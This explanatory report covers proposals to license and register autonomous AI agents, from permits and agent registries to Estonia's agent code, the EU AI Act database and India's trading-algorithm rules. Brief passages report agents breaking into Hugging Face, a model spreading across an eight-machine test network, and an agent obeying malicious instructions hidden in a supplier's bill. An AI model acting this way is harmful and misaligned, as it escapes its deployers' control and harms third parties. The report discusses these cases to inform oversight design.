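# Licensing and Credentialing of Autonomous AI Agents

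## What would it mean to license an AI agent?

Licensing an AI agent would mean requiring software that can act on its own to pass an outside body's tests and get that body's permission before it does certain kinds of work unsupervised. The idea is modelled on occupational and driving licences, which states require people to earn by meeting a standard before they practise medicine or drive. It has recently moved from essays into draft law. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills in 2026 that would have licensed companies to treat patients through AI, but neither state passed one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, warned technology firms that calling themselves providers does not remove their need for authorisation, as Stan reported in *UK finance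 watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026). The term also covers proposals to license the software itself, the engineers who write it or the people who use it.

### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that uses tools to act in an environment towards a goal, without a person choosing each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how agents are usually built. A large language model does the planning. Software called a "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. The system runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, takes it, observes what happened and plans again. The report does not count a system without this loop as an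 agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, draws the line differently, using working criteria rather than a settled definition. A system had to operate with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in its surroundings rather than merely converse, and adapt to new tasks. The last criterion suits a survey of general-purpose products, but it would be a poor one for licensing because it excludes agents with a single narrow job, which would be the easiest for an examiner to test.

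For example, a company has an invoice agent that reads suppliers' bills and drafts the payments, and a clerk approves each payment before any money leaves the account. The software firm that built the agent is its developer. The company is its deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and on whose behalf it acts. The company now wants the agent to pay bills of up to $5,000 without the clerk's approval.

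### Ability, permission and autonomy

Granting the company's request would change the agent's permission and autonomy, but not its ability. The agent would be allowed to release money as well as draft the payment instruction. Its autonomy, or how far it works without a person's involvement, would increase because the clerk would stop checking its work. Its ability to read bills and prepare payments would stay the same, so someone has to decide whether it is already good enough to work without that check.

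*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for treating an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice and defines five levels according to the user's role. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) similarly separates ability from permission. An agent may be capable of an action, and may even have valid access to the account, when the evidence no longer justifies letting it act.

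Usage in the field is looser than this. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex task that an agent can complete from end to end at a set success rate, a measure of ability. By that definition, the invoice agent is equally autonomous with or without the clerk. Even advocates of the distinction use imprecise wording. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) is an opinion piece about what agents have authority to do, though "can do" in its title suggests ability. This matters for licensing because anyone who treats autonomy as a kind of skill will see a high test score as enough reason to remove the supervisor.

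### Registration, certification, licence and permit

Human occupations already have terms for different kinds of official approval, and the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, explains most of them. Registration puts a person's name on a list. A building contractor in a state that requires it must report a name, an address and the services on offer before starting work, but need not prove any training. Certification is voluntary and restricts the use of a title. A person can draw blood for a living without a certificate, but only someone who has met the certifying association's standard may use the title "Certified Phlebotomist". A licence restricts the work itself. Nobody may practise as a physician without one, and licensed physicians answer to a board that the state appoints. A permit is a licence limited to named actions,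 amounts, places or times, such as the learner's permit that lets a new driver onto the road only with an experienced driver in the next seat.

A credential is a licence if the law forbids the work to anyone without it, whatever its official label. The governors' guide points out that a "certified nurse aide" in the United States holds a licence, because nobody can do the job in a federally regulated nursing facility without the certificate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classes many teachers' certificates as licences for the same reason. A worker can also need both a licence and a certification. *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*, from the National Registry of EMTs, explains that the registry, a private non-profit body, certifies emergency medical staff, while state offices license them.

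Registration would record that the invoice agent exists and who is responsible for it. Certification would add that a third party had found the agent met some standard for handling bills. Either could take the form of a credential, a digitally signed statement that a bank or supplier can check by computer. Both would leave the company free to switch off the clerk's approval, whereas a licence would take that decision away from the company. The natural form of licence here is a permit limited to bills, with a maximum of $5,000.

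Nebraska's test for licensing human occupations, which the governors' guide quotes, can also be applied to AI agents. It requires that the work could do enough harm to the public, that practitioners work independently and cannot be closely supervised, that the law can clearly define the scope of practice, and that the work is not mostly something the general public does anyway. The invoice agent does not meet the independence requirement if a clerk supervises it. Without the clerk it does, and its scope is easy to define. A general-purpose agent that browses, writes code and sends messages also meets that requirement, but nobody can define its scope in a sentence. Licensing is therefore often most difficult for the agents that would be hardest to supervise.

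### The parts of a professional licence

A professional licence combines several mechanisms, some of which transfer to software better than others. CareerOneStop's *Licensed occupations*, a guide for American job-seekers, lists the usual requirements as specified training, a logged amount of work experience, and an examination. UW-Stevens Point's *Program Integrity Professional Licenses* adds that a licence usually lasts for a limited term and needs renewal. Licensing also involves a defined scope of practice, a disciplinary body and, in the riskier professions, insurance.

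An examination tests a sample of what a candidate knows, and the examiner infers the rest. Software can easily take the same examination ten thousand times, but the inference is less reliable for software than for a person. An examiner who watches a bookkeeper handle a complicated bill correctly can assume that the same person will manage a simple one. Reid and colleagues describe language-model agents as "jagged", strong in some domains and weak in others, and sensitive to small changes in the wording of their instructions. They also distinguish succeeding once from succeeding consistently over repeated trials, and a company needs consistency from an agent that pays its bills.

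Supervised practice gives the candidate real cases while someone else can still catch the mistakes. It carries over well to AI agents, and the invoice agent is in effect already doing it. A proposal publicised by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, would apply the same sequence to medical AI. A model would first have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing examinations, then work in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It could then receive a licence for a defined scope, with renewal every year or two.

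Scope probably transfers best to agents. A human professional is required to stay within a limit but can break it. For an agent, the company can build the limit into the payment system, which would then refuse a transfer of $5,001 whatever the agent's output. This works only for limits that a machine can check. Shajari warns that encoding a requirement in a policy gives no protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. The payment system can enforce a $5,000 limit, but it can't enforce a rule to pay only genuine bills, at least not by the same means.

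Continuing duties are harder to apply to agents. A doctor who renews a licence is recognisably the same practitioner who earned it, and courses keep the doctor's knowledge current. An agent can become a materially different system overnight. Shajari lists a new model, prompt, tool, configuration, memory, learned skill or harness as changes that can cause this, and some experimental agents revise their own prompts and memory while they work. An agent's surroundings can change too. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluators assumed a certain level of market volatility. A severe disruption would undo the basis of its authorisation even if its code stayed the same. The invoice agent would be in a similar position if the company bought a foreign subsidiary with unfamiliar suppliers. The software counterpart of continuing education is therefore recertification, which means testing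 the agent again after a set time or after a change. Changes will often make this necessary long before the set time is up.

Professional discipline removes bad practitioners and gives the others a reason to be careful. But as Shajari notes, AI agents do not respond to career or reputational incentives or face penalties as people do, and an organisation cannot count on them to hold back in unusual circumstances as a trusted employee might. Revocation, the withdrawal of a licence before it expires, would still stop an agent, but the threat of revocation deters only the people and companies behind the agent.

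Licensing an agent is more complicated because it can be copied. All the copies can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human clerks make different ones. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, has said an agent can affect more people's health in a single day than any licensed clinician. Copying also helps the regulator, because one revocation can reach every copy, but it makes revocation more disruptive. When a board suspends a doctor, the patients can go to another doctor. If an authority suspended an agent that thousands of companies used to pay their suppliers, all of them would need another way to pay that afternoon, and an authority that foresaw this might well hesitate.

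Finally, insurance means that an injured person can recover money from someone. An agent owns nothing, so the insurance has to cover a person or a company. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, requires companies that provide care through AI to be bonded and to carry insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. The Idaho and Iowa bills use it as their template.

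### Who would hold the licence

Of the candidates for licensing, the model has had the most political attention. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asking Congress in 2023 for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Licensing a model's release determines whether a developer may make the model available at all. Licensing an agent's use applies once the model is available, and determines what a particular system built on it may do, for whom and within what limits.

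A licence attached to the model would be a very blunt way to govern use. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and that only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Three approvals would cover most of that market, but the company still wouldn't know whether this harness, connected to this bank account, pays the right supplier. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues on similar grounds for approving a system for a specific deployment. In 2021, Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI* had already suggested that applications, such as a tool for diagnosing cancer, should need licences according to their power and complexity.

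In practice, a tester tests the assembled agent, with its model, harness and tools fixed. The American Medical Association has settled on a similar approach. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?* it answers "not AI", but its later framework for clinical agents uses the term licensure, which a footnote defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". But software cannot answer a complaint or pay damages, so the license has to name someone else who can.

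A company could hold the licence. In a 2026 bill in the Iowa Legislature, the licence-holder is "a corporate or legal entity", and the Cicero Institute describes its own approach as regulating the service instead of the code. Nonalgorithmic objects that this loses what makes a physician's licence valuable. A medical board can question a physician about a decision and discipline the physician for it. The board can fine a company or close it down, but software made the decision, and under the Cicero bill the one physician in the structure bears no automatic professional liability for it.

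Licensing individual engineers would again provide a person to hold accountable. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), already under discussion in 2024, proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. They would train to a common standard, prove their competence, follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and risk their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's leading example is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19, some of which went from design to deployment within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in the tools and judged none ready for patients. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of the scheme but doubted that it was feasible. Agents pose a further problem because the engineer has no say over which account a deployer later connects, or whether anyone reviews the payments,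 so even a competent engineer's agent can do harm if the deployer is careless.

The last candidate for a licence is the human user. The "AI driver's licence", a proposal that followed Altman's call, would have required anyone using an advanced AI system to study its technical and ethical basics for roughly five to twelve hours and pass an exam. An international standards body would have written the requirements, independent organisations would have issued the licences, and the companies offering the systems would have had to check that their customers held one. The scheme suits a chatbot, which a person directs prompt by prompt, better than an agent, which is meant to work without that direction. Once the invoice agent makes payments on its own, the clerk's training doesn't affect what it pays. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the possibility of a tougher version,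 a credential that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI-produced work the holder signs. This would give an injured party someone to sue, but it assumes that a person still signs the work.

The company that deploys the invoice agent seems the most sensible holder of its permit. It chooses the account, the limit and the amount of human review, and it benefits from replacing the clerk. But it did not build the agent and may not know when the developer changes it. A workable permit would therefore have to name both the version that was tested and the company responsible for it. A bank receiving a payment instruction would need some way to confirm both.

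## What would a registry of agents record, and how would anyone check it?

Suppose the bank receives an instruction to pay one of the company's suppliers $4,000. The bank can see which account the money would leave, but not whether a clerk or an agent wrote the instruction, which version of the agent it was, or whom to call if the same agent starts sending a hundred instructions a minute. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that after an incident involving an AI system, people may not know whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut the system down. A registry would keep a record of each agent and let others look it up.

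In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced them, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that victims would have no one to claim against if a deployer hid its involvement or an agent ran with nobody behind it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the missing link, which would connect an agent's acts to a person or company that others can investigate or sue, much as know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their clients.

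A registry would identify a defendant, but a court would still have to decide whether that defendant is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployer can admit to running an agent and still deny liability for conduct the deployer neither directed nor foresaw.

### What an identifier attaches to

A registry could assign an identifier to a model, a company or a single running copy of an agent. With a model identifier, every invoice agent built on that model would share one number, which would help with a recall but wouldn't show which copy paid the wrong supplier. A company identifier would show whom to sue, but not which of the company's agents to switch off.

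Chan and colleagues propose identifying each running copy of a system, which they call an instance and define by a particular user and a history of interaction. A single chat session is roughly one instance. Two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The proposed identifier therefore combines a system number that all copies share with an instance number that belongs to one copy. The system number would change if the underlying model changed.

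Existing labels do less than a registry would. An API token, the string that software uses to log in to a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that service. If one service cancels the token, the agent can still use others. An agent can also state its name in a request, but any other program can copy that name.

Chan and colleagues suggest that, in a first version, the identifier would lead to the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created it or that it created. In their example, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several hosting companies and has them make phone calls. The police can follow the links between identifiers from one call back to the original agent and its user. A careful scammer could break the chain of identifiers by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

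*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later separated three functions that a single record can blur. Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links them to the agent. The paper compares it to a car's number plate, which can be traced to a responsible person without displaying their name. Certification is a separate step, and the agent ID holds the information from both. For the invoice agent, the ID would hold a link to the company, a tester's statement about the version it tested, and the $5,000 limit.

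Hadfield and colleagues would put much the same information in an "agent profile", including a "bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, the evaluations and the provider. They also require the system to handle agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A single permit naming the tested version and its deployer could cover all the copies, since testing and registering every 20-millisecond copy separately would be impractical. Each copy could carry a short-lived number that links it to the permit.

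### Tiers, bonds and rules

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration adds a description of the agent and gives its deployer legal protection. According to Blycha and colleagues, the description covers the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and a classification of its autonomy. Full registration requires the deployer to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and to adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

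Werbach wants deployers to register voluntarily, in return for limited liability. Courts could remove the protection by "piercing the veil", as they do when owners abuse a company. The records would give insurers the information to price cover for agents, and cheaper cover would draw in more deployers without a government mandate.

Capping deployers' liability to encourage registration would leave victims to bear any loss above the cap. The bond would reduce that burden, but it comes only with full registration, while the cap applies from one level below. The cap is also worth most to deployers who expect large claims, so it could attract the riskiest of the honest ones, though not scammers, who plan to disappear and so have no use for it.

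The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would register each agent to an identified legal person, who would sign machine-readable rules stating what the agent is authorised to do. Before each significant action, software would check the proposed act against the rules of every party involved, then allow it, block it or pass it to a human. The architecture works best if each agent is registered when it is created, because otherwise there is no record of who authorised what it did before registration.

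Blycha and colleagues contrast this with Werbach's scheme, which deals with a breach afterwards through liability, the bond and dispute resolution. Their architecture would block a payment over the invoice agent's limit, while Werbach's scheme would help someone recover money already lost. The two could work together, since a spending limit cannot catch a forged bill and the bond could then help recover the loss. The architecture has not yet been tested in the real world, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

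### One check, step by step

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) specifies a check in enough detail to follow. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft. In Drake's design, a single registry keeps the records, while competing registrars enrol agents and issue their credentials.

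Suppose the invoice agent has enrolled. It controls a private key, a secret number for signing messages. Its registrar has issued a credential that contains the agent's permanent identifier and the matching public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures.

1. The agent sends the bank its credential and a payment instruction signed with the private key. The signature covers the contents, the destination address, the time and a random number that the agent uses only once.
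2. The bank looks up the identifier in the registry and finds which registrar is currently responsible for the agent. It then fetches that registrar's public keys.
3. The bank uses those keys to check the registrar's signature on the credential, and confirms that the credential has not expired.
4. The bank uses the public key inside the credential to check the signature on the instruction. A thief who copied the credential would fail here for want of the private key. If someone had changed $4,000 to $40,000 on the way, the signature would no longer match the contents. If someone sent the same instruction twice, the bank would recognise the random number.
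5. For a large payment, the bank asks the registrar whether the credential is still valid, in case something changed after the registrar issued it.

Nobody can revoke an identity in Drake's design, so the last step can't support licensing on its own. A regulator would have to issue the agent's permit as a separate credential linked to the permanent identifier, and the bank would have to check whether the regulator had withdrawn it.

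These checks address three attacks that Chan and colleagues distinguished in 2024: altering an ID in transit, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. They cannot show that the information behind the ID is correct. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. The checks also don't show that the agent is behaving properly. Drake acknowledges that malware on the agent's machine may be able to use the agent's key. An agent that obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's bill would also pass all five steps.

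Drake's central record also leaves out the deployer's contact details and the agent's capabilities and certifications. After the check, the bank would know that this was the same agent it dealt with last week, but not who is responsible for it. The bank would have to learn that from another credential, or from the registrar if the registrar collected it.

### Making false identities expensive

A software key costs almost nothing to make, so a fraudster could enrol ten thousand agents and have them vouch for one another, or discard each one as soon as it acquired a bad record. To address this, Drake proposes tying each identity to a physical device, either a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip found in many computers) or a security token like those employees plug into a laptop.

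The manufacturer certifies something unique to each device, such as a key or a serial number. During enrolment, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends a fresh challenge that only that device can answer. The registrar then computes a fingerprint of the device, and the registry rejects the enrolment if the fingerprint already belongs to another identity. The registry never frees a fingerprint for reuse, even after the agent is retired. Ten thousand identities would therefore require ten thousand devices, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $30 each. That might deter a spammer, but not someone who needs only one false identity for a large fraud.

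Only the top two of the draft's five tiers offer this protection. The other three accept keys that the holder or a cloud provider can often create in quantity. An invoice agent on a rented cloud server would normally fall into one of these lower tiers unless the company gave it a physical token. The protection also depends on honest registrars. A dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints to pass off software keys as hardware keys, and Drake concedes that the central index could not detect this by itself. The system is still in beta, and Drake runs it. Its registrar does not yet use the draft's current enrolment procedure for security chips, which has been tried on only four chips.

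### Who keeps the register

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five existing designs. The MCP Registry is a central catalogue of servers that give agents access to tools and data. Publishers must prove who they are through an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a company-run directory that automatically lists agents customers build with certain Microsoft tools. Customers manage these agents much like staff accounts. Under Google's A2A protocol, whoever runs an agent publishes a description of it on their own website. AGNTCY and NANDA spread signed records across many servers.

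The designs differ most in how they withdraw credentials. With a self-published description, a counterparty learns of a change only when it fetches the page again, and the agent's owner has little reason to post bad news quickly. NANDA uses lists of withdrawn credentials, and Singh and colleagues say a withdrawal can take effect in under a second. They favour distributed systems because a central registry is a single point of failure and a company's directory can lock its customers in. Several of them are building NANDA or AGNTCY, so they have a stake in both the speed claim and the preference for distributed systems.

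Most of these systems exist to help agents find tools or one another. A licensing registry has the narrower job of giving one authoritative answer on whether an agent's permission is still valid, and a central register suits that job better. Drake's further reason for a single registry is that, if there were two, the same device could obtain an identity from each. To reduce the risk of relying on one operator, the draft requires backup records that would let a successor take over.

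Blycha and colleagues also think a conventional register would do, like those for companies and land. The government could run it or accredit someone else to, but the registrar should be independent of every deployer. Microsoft's directory would not be independent enough to serve as a public register, since Microsoft would be vouching for agents built with its own products. Werbach prefers a blockchain, partly because it could hold and pay out the bonds automatically, but someone would still have to decide whether the agent had caused the loss.

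### Can counterparties enforce registration?

Blycha and colleagues would make registration a condition of significant economic activity, as it already is for companies that trade and cars that use public roads. Banks, shops and other agents would enforce the rule by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, is a precedent. Chan and colleagues note that it became the norm without central enforcement, helped by browsers that warned users away from sites without it.

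Agents have no equivalent of the few popular browsers through which most people reach the web. The first online shop to refuse unregistered agents would lose their business to other shops. Chan and colleagues accept that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Banks are in a better position because they already have to identify their customers, and a government could order them to ask for an agent's ID before a large transfer. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials in settings like this, where agents without an ID would get slower service instead of being banned.

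A counterparty also has to notice that it is dealing with an agent. An agent working in a person's ordinary browser and logged in as that person can look like the person. Websites use CAPTCHAs, small tests meant to tell humans from software, but Chan and colleagues regarded these as a stopgap because software was getting better at passing them. The bank would still know whose account it was, so someone would be responsible for the payment. But a company could avoid the permit by giving its invoice agent the clerk's password.

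Large platforms may impose their own rules on such agents. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* treats a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as a test of whether platforms or open protocols will govern what agents may do online. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for authenticating agents to platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such standards would let a cooperative agent identify itself but wouldn't expose an agent posing as a person.

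Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no hosting company to assign an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. That would help a hobbyist who wanted to register. Being unregistered would hinder a criminal only when the agent needed something that a counterparty could withhold, such as a bank account or computing power, so the lack of an ID wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a network.

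Blycha and colleagues accept this limit and leave break-ins to network security. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made the break-in trivial. Such an agent would be refused only when it tried to trade, and it would have more trading partners as the number of unregistered agents grew. Hadfield and colleagues add that an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency.

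A foreign deployer could register truthfully and still be out of reach, because a victim might have to sue in a country whose courts offered little help. Deployers could also look for a lenient registrar, as shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules. Drake's draft leaves each counterparty free to prefer registrars in its own country. A small shop can't investigate a foreign registrar the way a large bank can, so it would probably accept whatever its payment company accepted.

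Refusal therefore seems workable for regulated services that already check identity, but weak elsewhere. It could bring the invoice agent into a registry if the company wanted to operate openly, but it would do much less about the agents that victims would most want to trace.

### The surveillance objection

A permanent identifier would also make it easier to monitor the people who use agents. A personal agent might book its user's medical appointments, buy their train tickets and plan their evenings. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to that of browser cookies. Businesses could record where an identifier appeared and build a profile of its user, and a government could force a hosting company to reveal the user's name. They also worry that services would rank users by the information attached to their agents and unfairly turn some away.

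Hadfield and colleagues reply by proposing pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. These usually give each counterparty a different number for the same agent, so two shops cannot match their records. A third-party registry would hold the link to the responsible person and disclose it through due process if the agent caused harm. Blycha and colleagues similarly propose a register that does not display names. They also argue that an agent with its own limited credential reveals less than one that has to use its user's full login.

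This addresses the worry about shops better than the worry about governments, because the registry would still hold the link, and due process protects people only where courts can refuse the state. Checks can also leak information. If the bank asks about one agent before every payment, whoever answers learns when that agent is active and with whom it deals. The bank could avoid this by relying on saved data, but it might then miss a recent revocation. Downloading a list that covers many agents at once is a reasonable compromise, provided the bank refreshes it often.

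Chan and colleagues would reserve the stricter requirements for consequential actions, as would Hadfield and colleagues. For the invoice agent, the loss of privacy would be small because the bank already knows the company and sees its payments. The case for anonymity is much stronger for a personal agent that looks up train times.

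## What have governments done so far to register agents?

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill in November 2026 that would let people register a separate code for software that acts for them. European Union law provides for a database in which some agents must be registered from December 2027. India already requires stockbrokers to register trading algorithms with an exchange. Most of these algorithms are simpler than AI agents, but they too act without a person choosing each step.

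### Estonia's agent code

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced in June 2026 that Estonia would be the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an agent would be able to act for a person, company or organisation within limits that others could verify and audit. Its owner could restrict it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting up to a financial limit. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their rights, services and data.

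The plan builds on a system that Estonians already use. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which banks, pharmacies and state registries all use to identify that person. The code isn't secret, and it is useless to anyone else without the person's identity card or phone-based login and passcodes. Estonians can also formally authorize others to act for them. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, with rights the company has granted her, so the tax board knows who she is, what she may do and when her authority ends. If the company gives the same job to an AI agent, the tax board sees only the company's own login.

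In August, Ilves described a design that would close this gap. A person would receive a second code in the same format but from a visibly different series, probably beginning with 9, and a separate register would link it to its owner. The owner could then attach mandates to it, much as the company does for its accountant. All of the owner's agents would act through this one extra identity, since someone might run dozens of agents and replace them often. Ilves was giving a personal view of public discussions, and the government has since scaled back the plan.

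Estonia had a draft law by October, and officials had 12 days to respond to it. By 19 October, practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had criticised it, while other ministries had not commented, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The first version would have let companies register agents and individuals register several each. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government narrowed this to one agent per individual and would see how that worked before going further.

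The narrower scope excludes the invoice agent because a company deploys it. A proposal in Delaware instead starts with companies and would test a new legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company. The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee raised questions about the proposal in October 2026.

The most detailed criticism of the Estonian draft came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design the country's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, although the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, approved it. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registering an agent would not be enough to make it secure. In his view, agents should have to authenticate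 themselves and sign as securely as people do with an Estonian identity card. He warned that weakly protected agents with broad authority could make the whole system less secure.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. This aim is more modest than the one announced in June, when the prime minister wrote of "an AI personal identification code" in a post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). It is also easier to defend, since a code that identifies a person's software in general doesn't have to be updated whenever the model or prompt changes.

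Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register a unique agent code. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). Bills approved by the cabinet must still pass the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law.

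### What the Estonian code would prove

Suppose an Estonian's agent buys a ticket and gives the airline its owner's agent code. The register would link that code to a person. If the airline later complained about a thousand abandoned bookings made with that code, the authorities could find out on whose behalf the agent claimed to act.

The code would not show that the owner had agreed to this purchase. That would take a mandate stating what the agent may buy and for how much. The limited powers promised in June depend far more on such mandates than on the code. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* notes that Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what a register entry could prove.

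The number alone would not show that the message came from the owner's agent, either. If agent codes are as public as personal codes, anyone could copy one into a request, which is why Ansper asks for authentication and signatures. If several agents share a code, as they could in the design Ilves described, the airline could not tell which one had bought the ticket.

The code also would not show whether an agent is competent, because registration involves no test. A person could register an agent that books the wrong flight every time. An owner could also skip the code and hand over a credit card number, as Vahtras says some people may do now, and the agent would then look like an ordinary customer to the airline. The scheme could still be useful for honest owners who want a record of which acts were their own, but it gives a service little reason to trust the agent with more.

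### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bases its registration requirement on a system's purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, marking students, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Under Article 49, the developer of a system for one of these uses must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their own use of such a system, but private deployers need not.

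Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database. Each entry lists the developer, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. It also records whether the system is still on the market or has been recalled. Anyone can read most entries. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, while systems that help to run critical infrastructure go into national registers.

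The 2024 text has no separate category for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants has to be registered because of what it does, and so does a simple scoring program with the same purpose. An agent that writes code or books travel normally does not have to be registered, however little supervision it has. Neither does the invoice agent, because paying a company's bills is not on the list.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. A developer may sell one as an office assistant, and a customer may then use it to reject job applicants. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, including registration. This only partly solves the problem, because if the deployer doesn't register, the authorities have to learn about the change some other way.

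The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. As enacted in 2024, it still required developers to register these systems so that outsiders could see who had claimed the exemption.

The database lists products. An entry would help a journalist or regulator find out which hiring systems are on sale, but it doesn't identify a running copy or the private company using it. Before registering a system, the developer must assess it against the Act's requirements, and it must attach its declaration that the system complies. For most of the listed uses, the developer makes this assessment itself, and registration adds no further test. A developer that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

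These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The registration duty concerns the listed uses, so it now starts in December 2027.

### India's trading algorithms

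Many small investors in India trade through software connected to their broker's systems. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's stock markets, set rules for this in a circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. A broker may offer an algorithm to customers only after a stock exchange has approved it. The exchange then issues an identifier that every order placed by the algorithm must carry.

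The identifier lets the exchange trace a burst of strange orders to one algorithm and the broker responsible for it. SEBI also requires exchanges to have a "kill switch" that can stop orders with a particular identifier, so the exchange can shut off one faulty algorithm while the broker's other customers go on trading. Neither Estonia's code nor the EU's database offers anything comparable.

SEBI treats algorithms differently depending on whether users can see their logic. A "white box" algorithm follows logic that the user knows and could reproduce, such as splitting a large order into small ones over a day. The provider of a "black box" algorithm, whose logic is hidden from the user, must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

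An agent built on a large language model would probably count as a black box, since nobody could write down its logic for a user to reproduce. The duty to register again would then be awkward to apply, because the agent may trade differently after its developer updates the underlying model or after it reads different news stories. SEBI ties approval to a fixed piece of logic, which suits conventional algorithms much better because their trading rules change only when somebody edits them.

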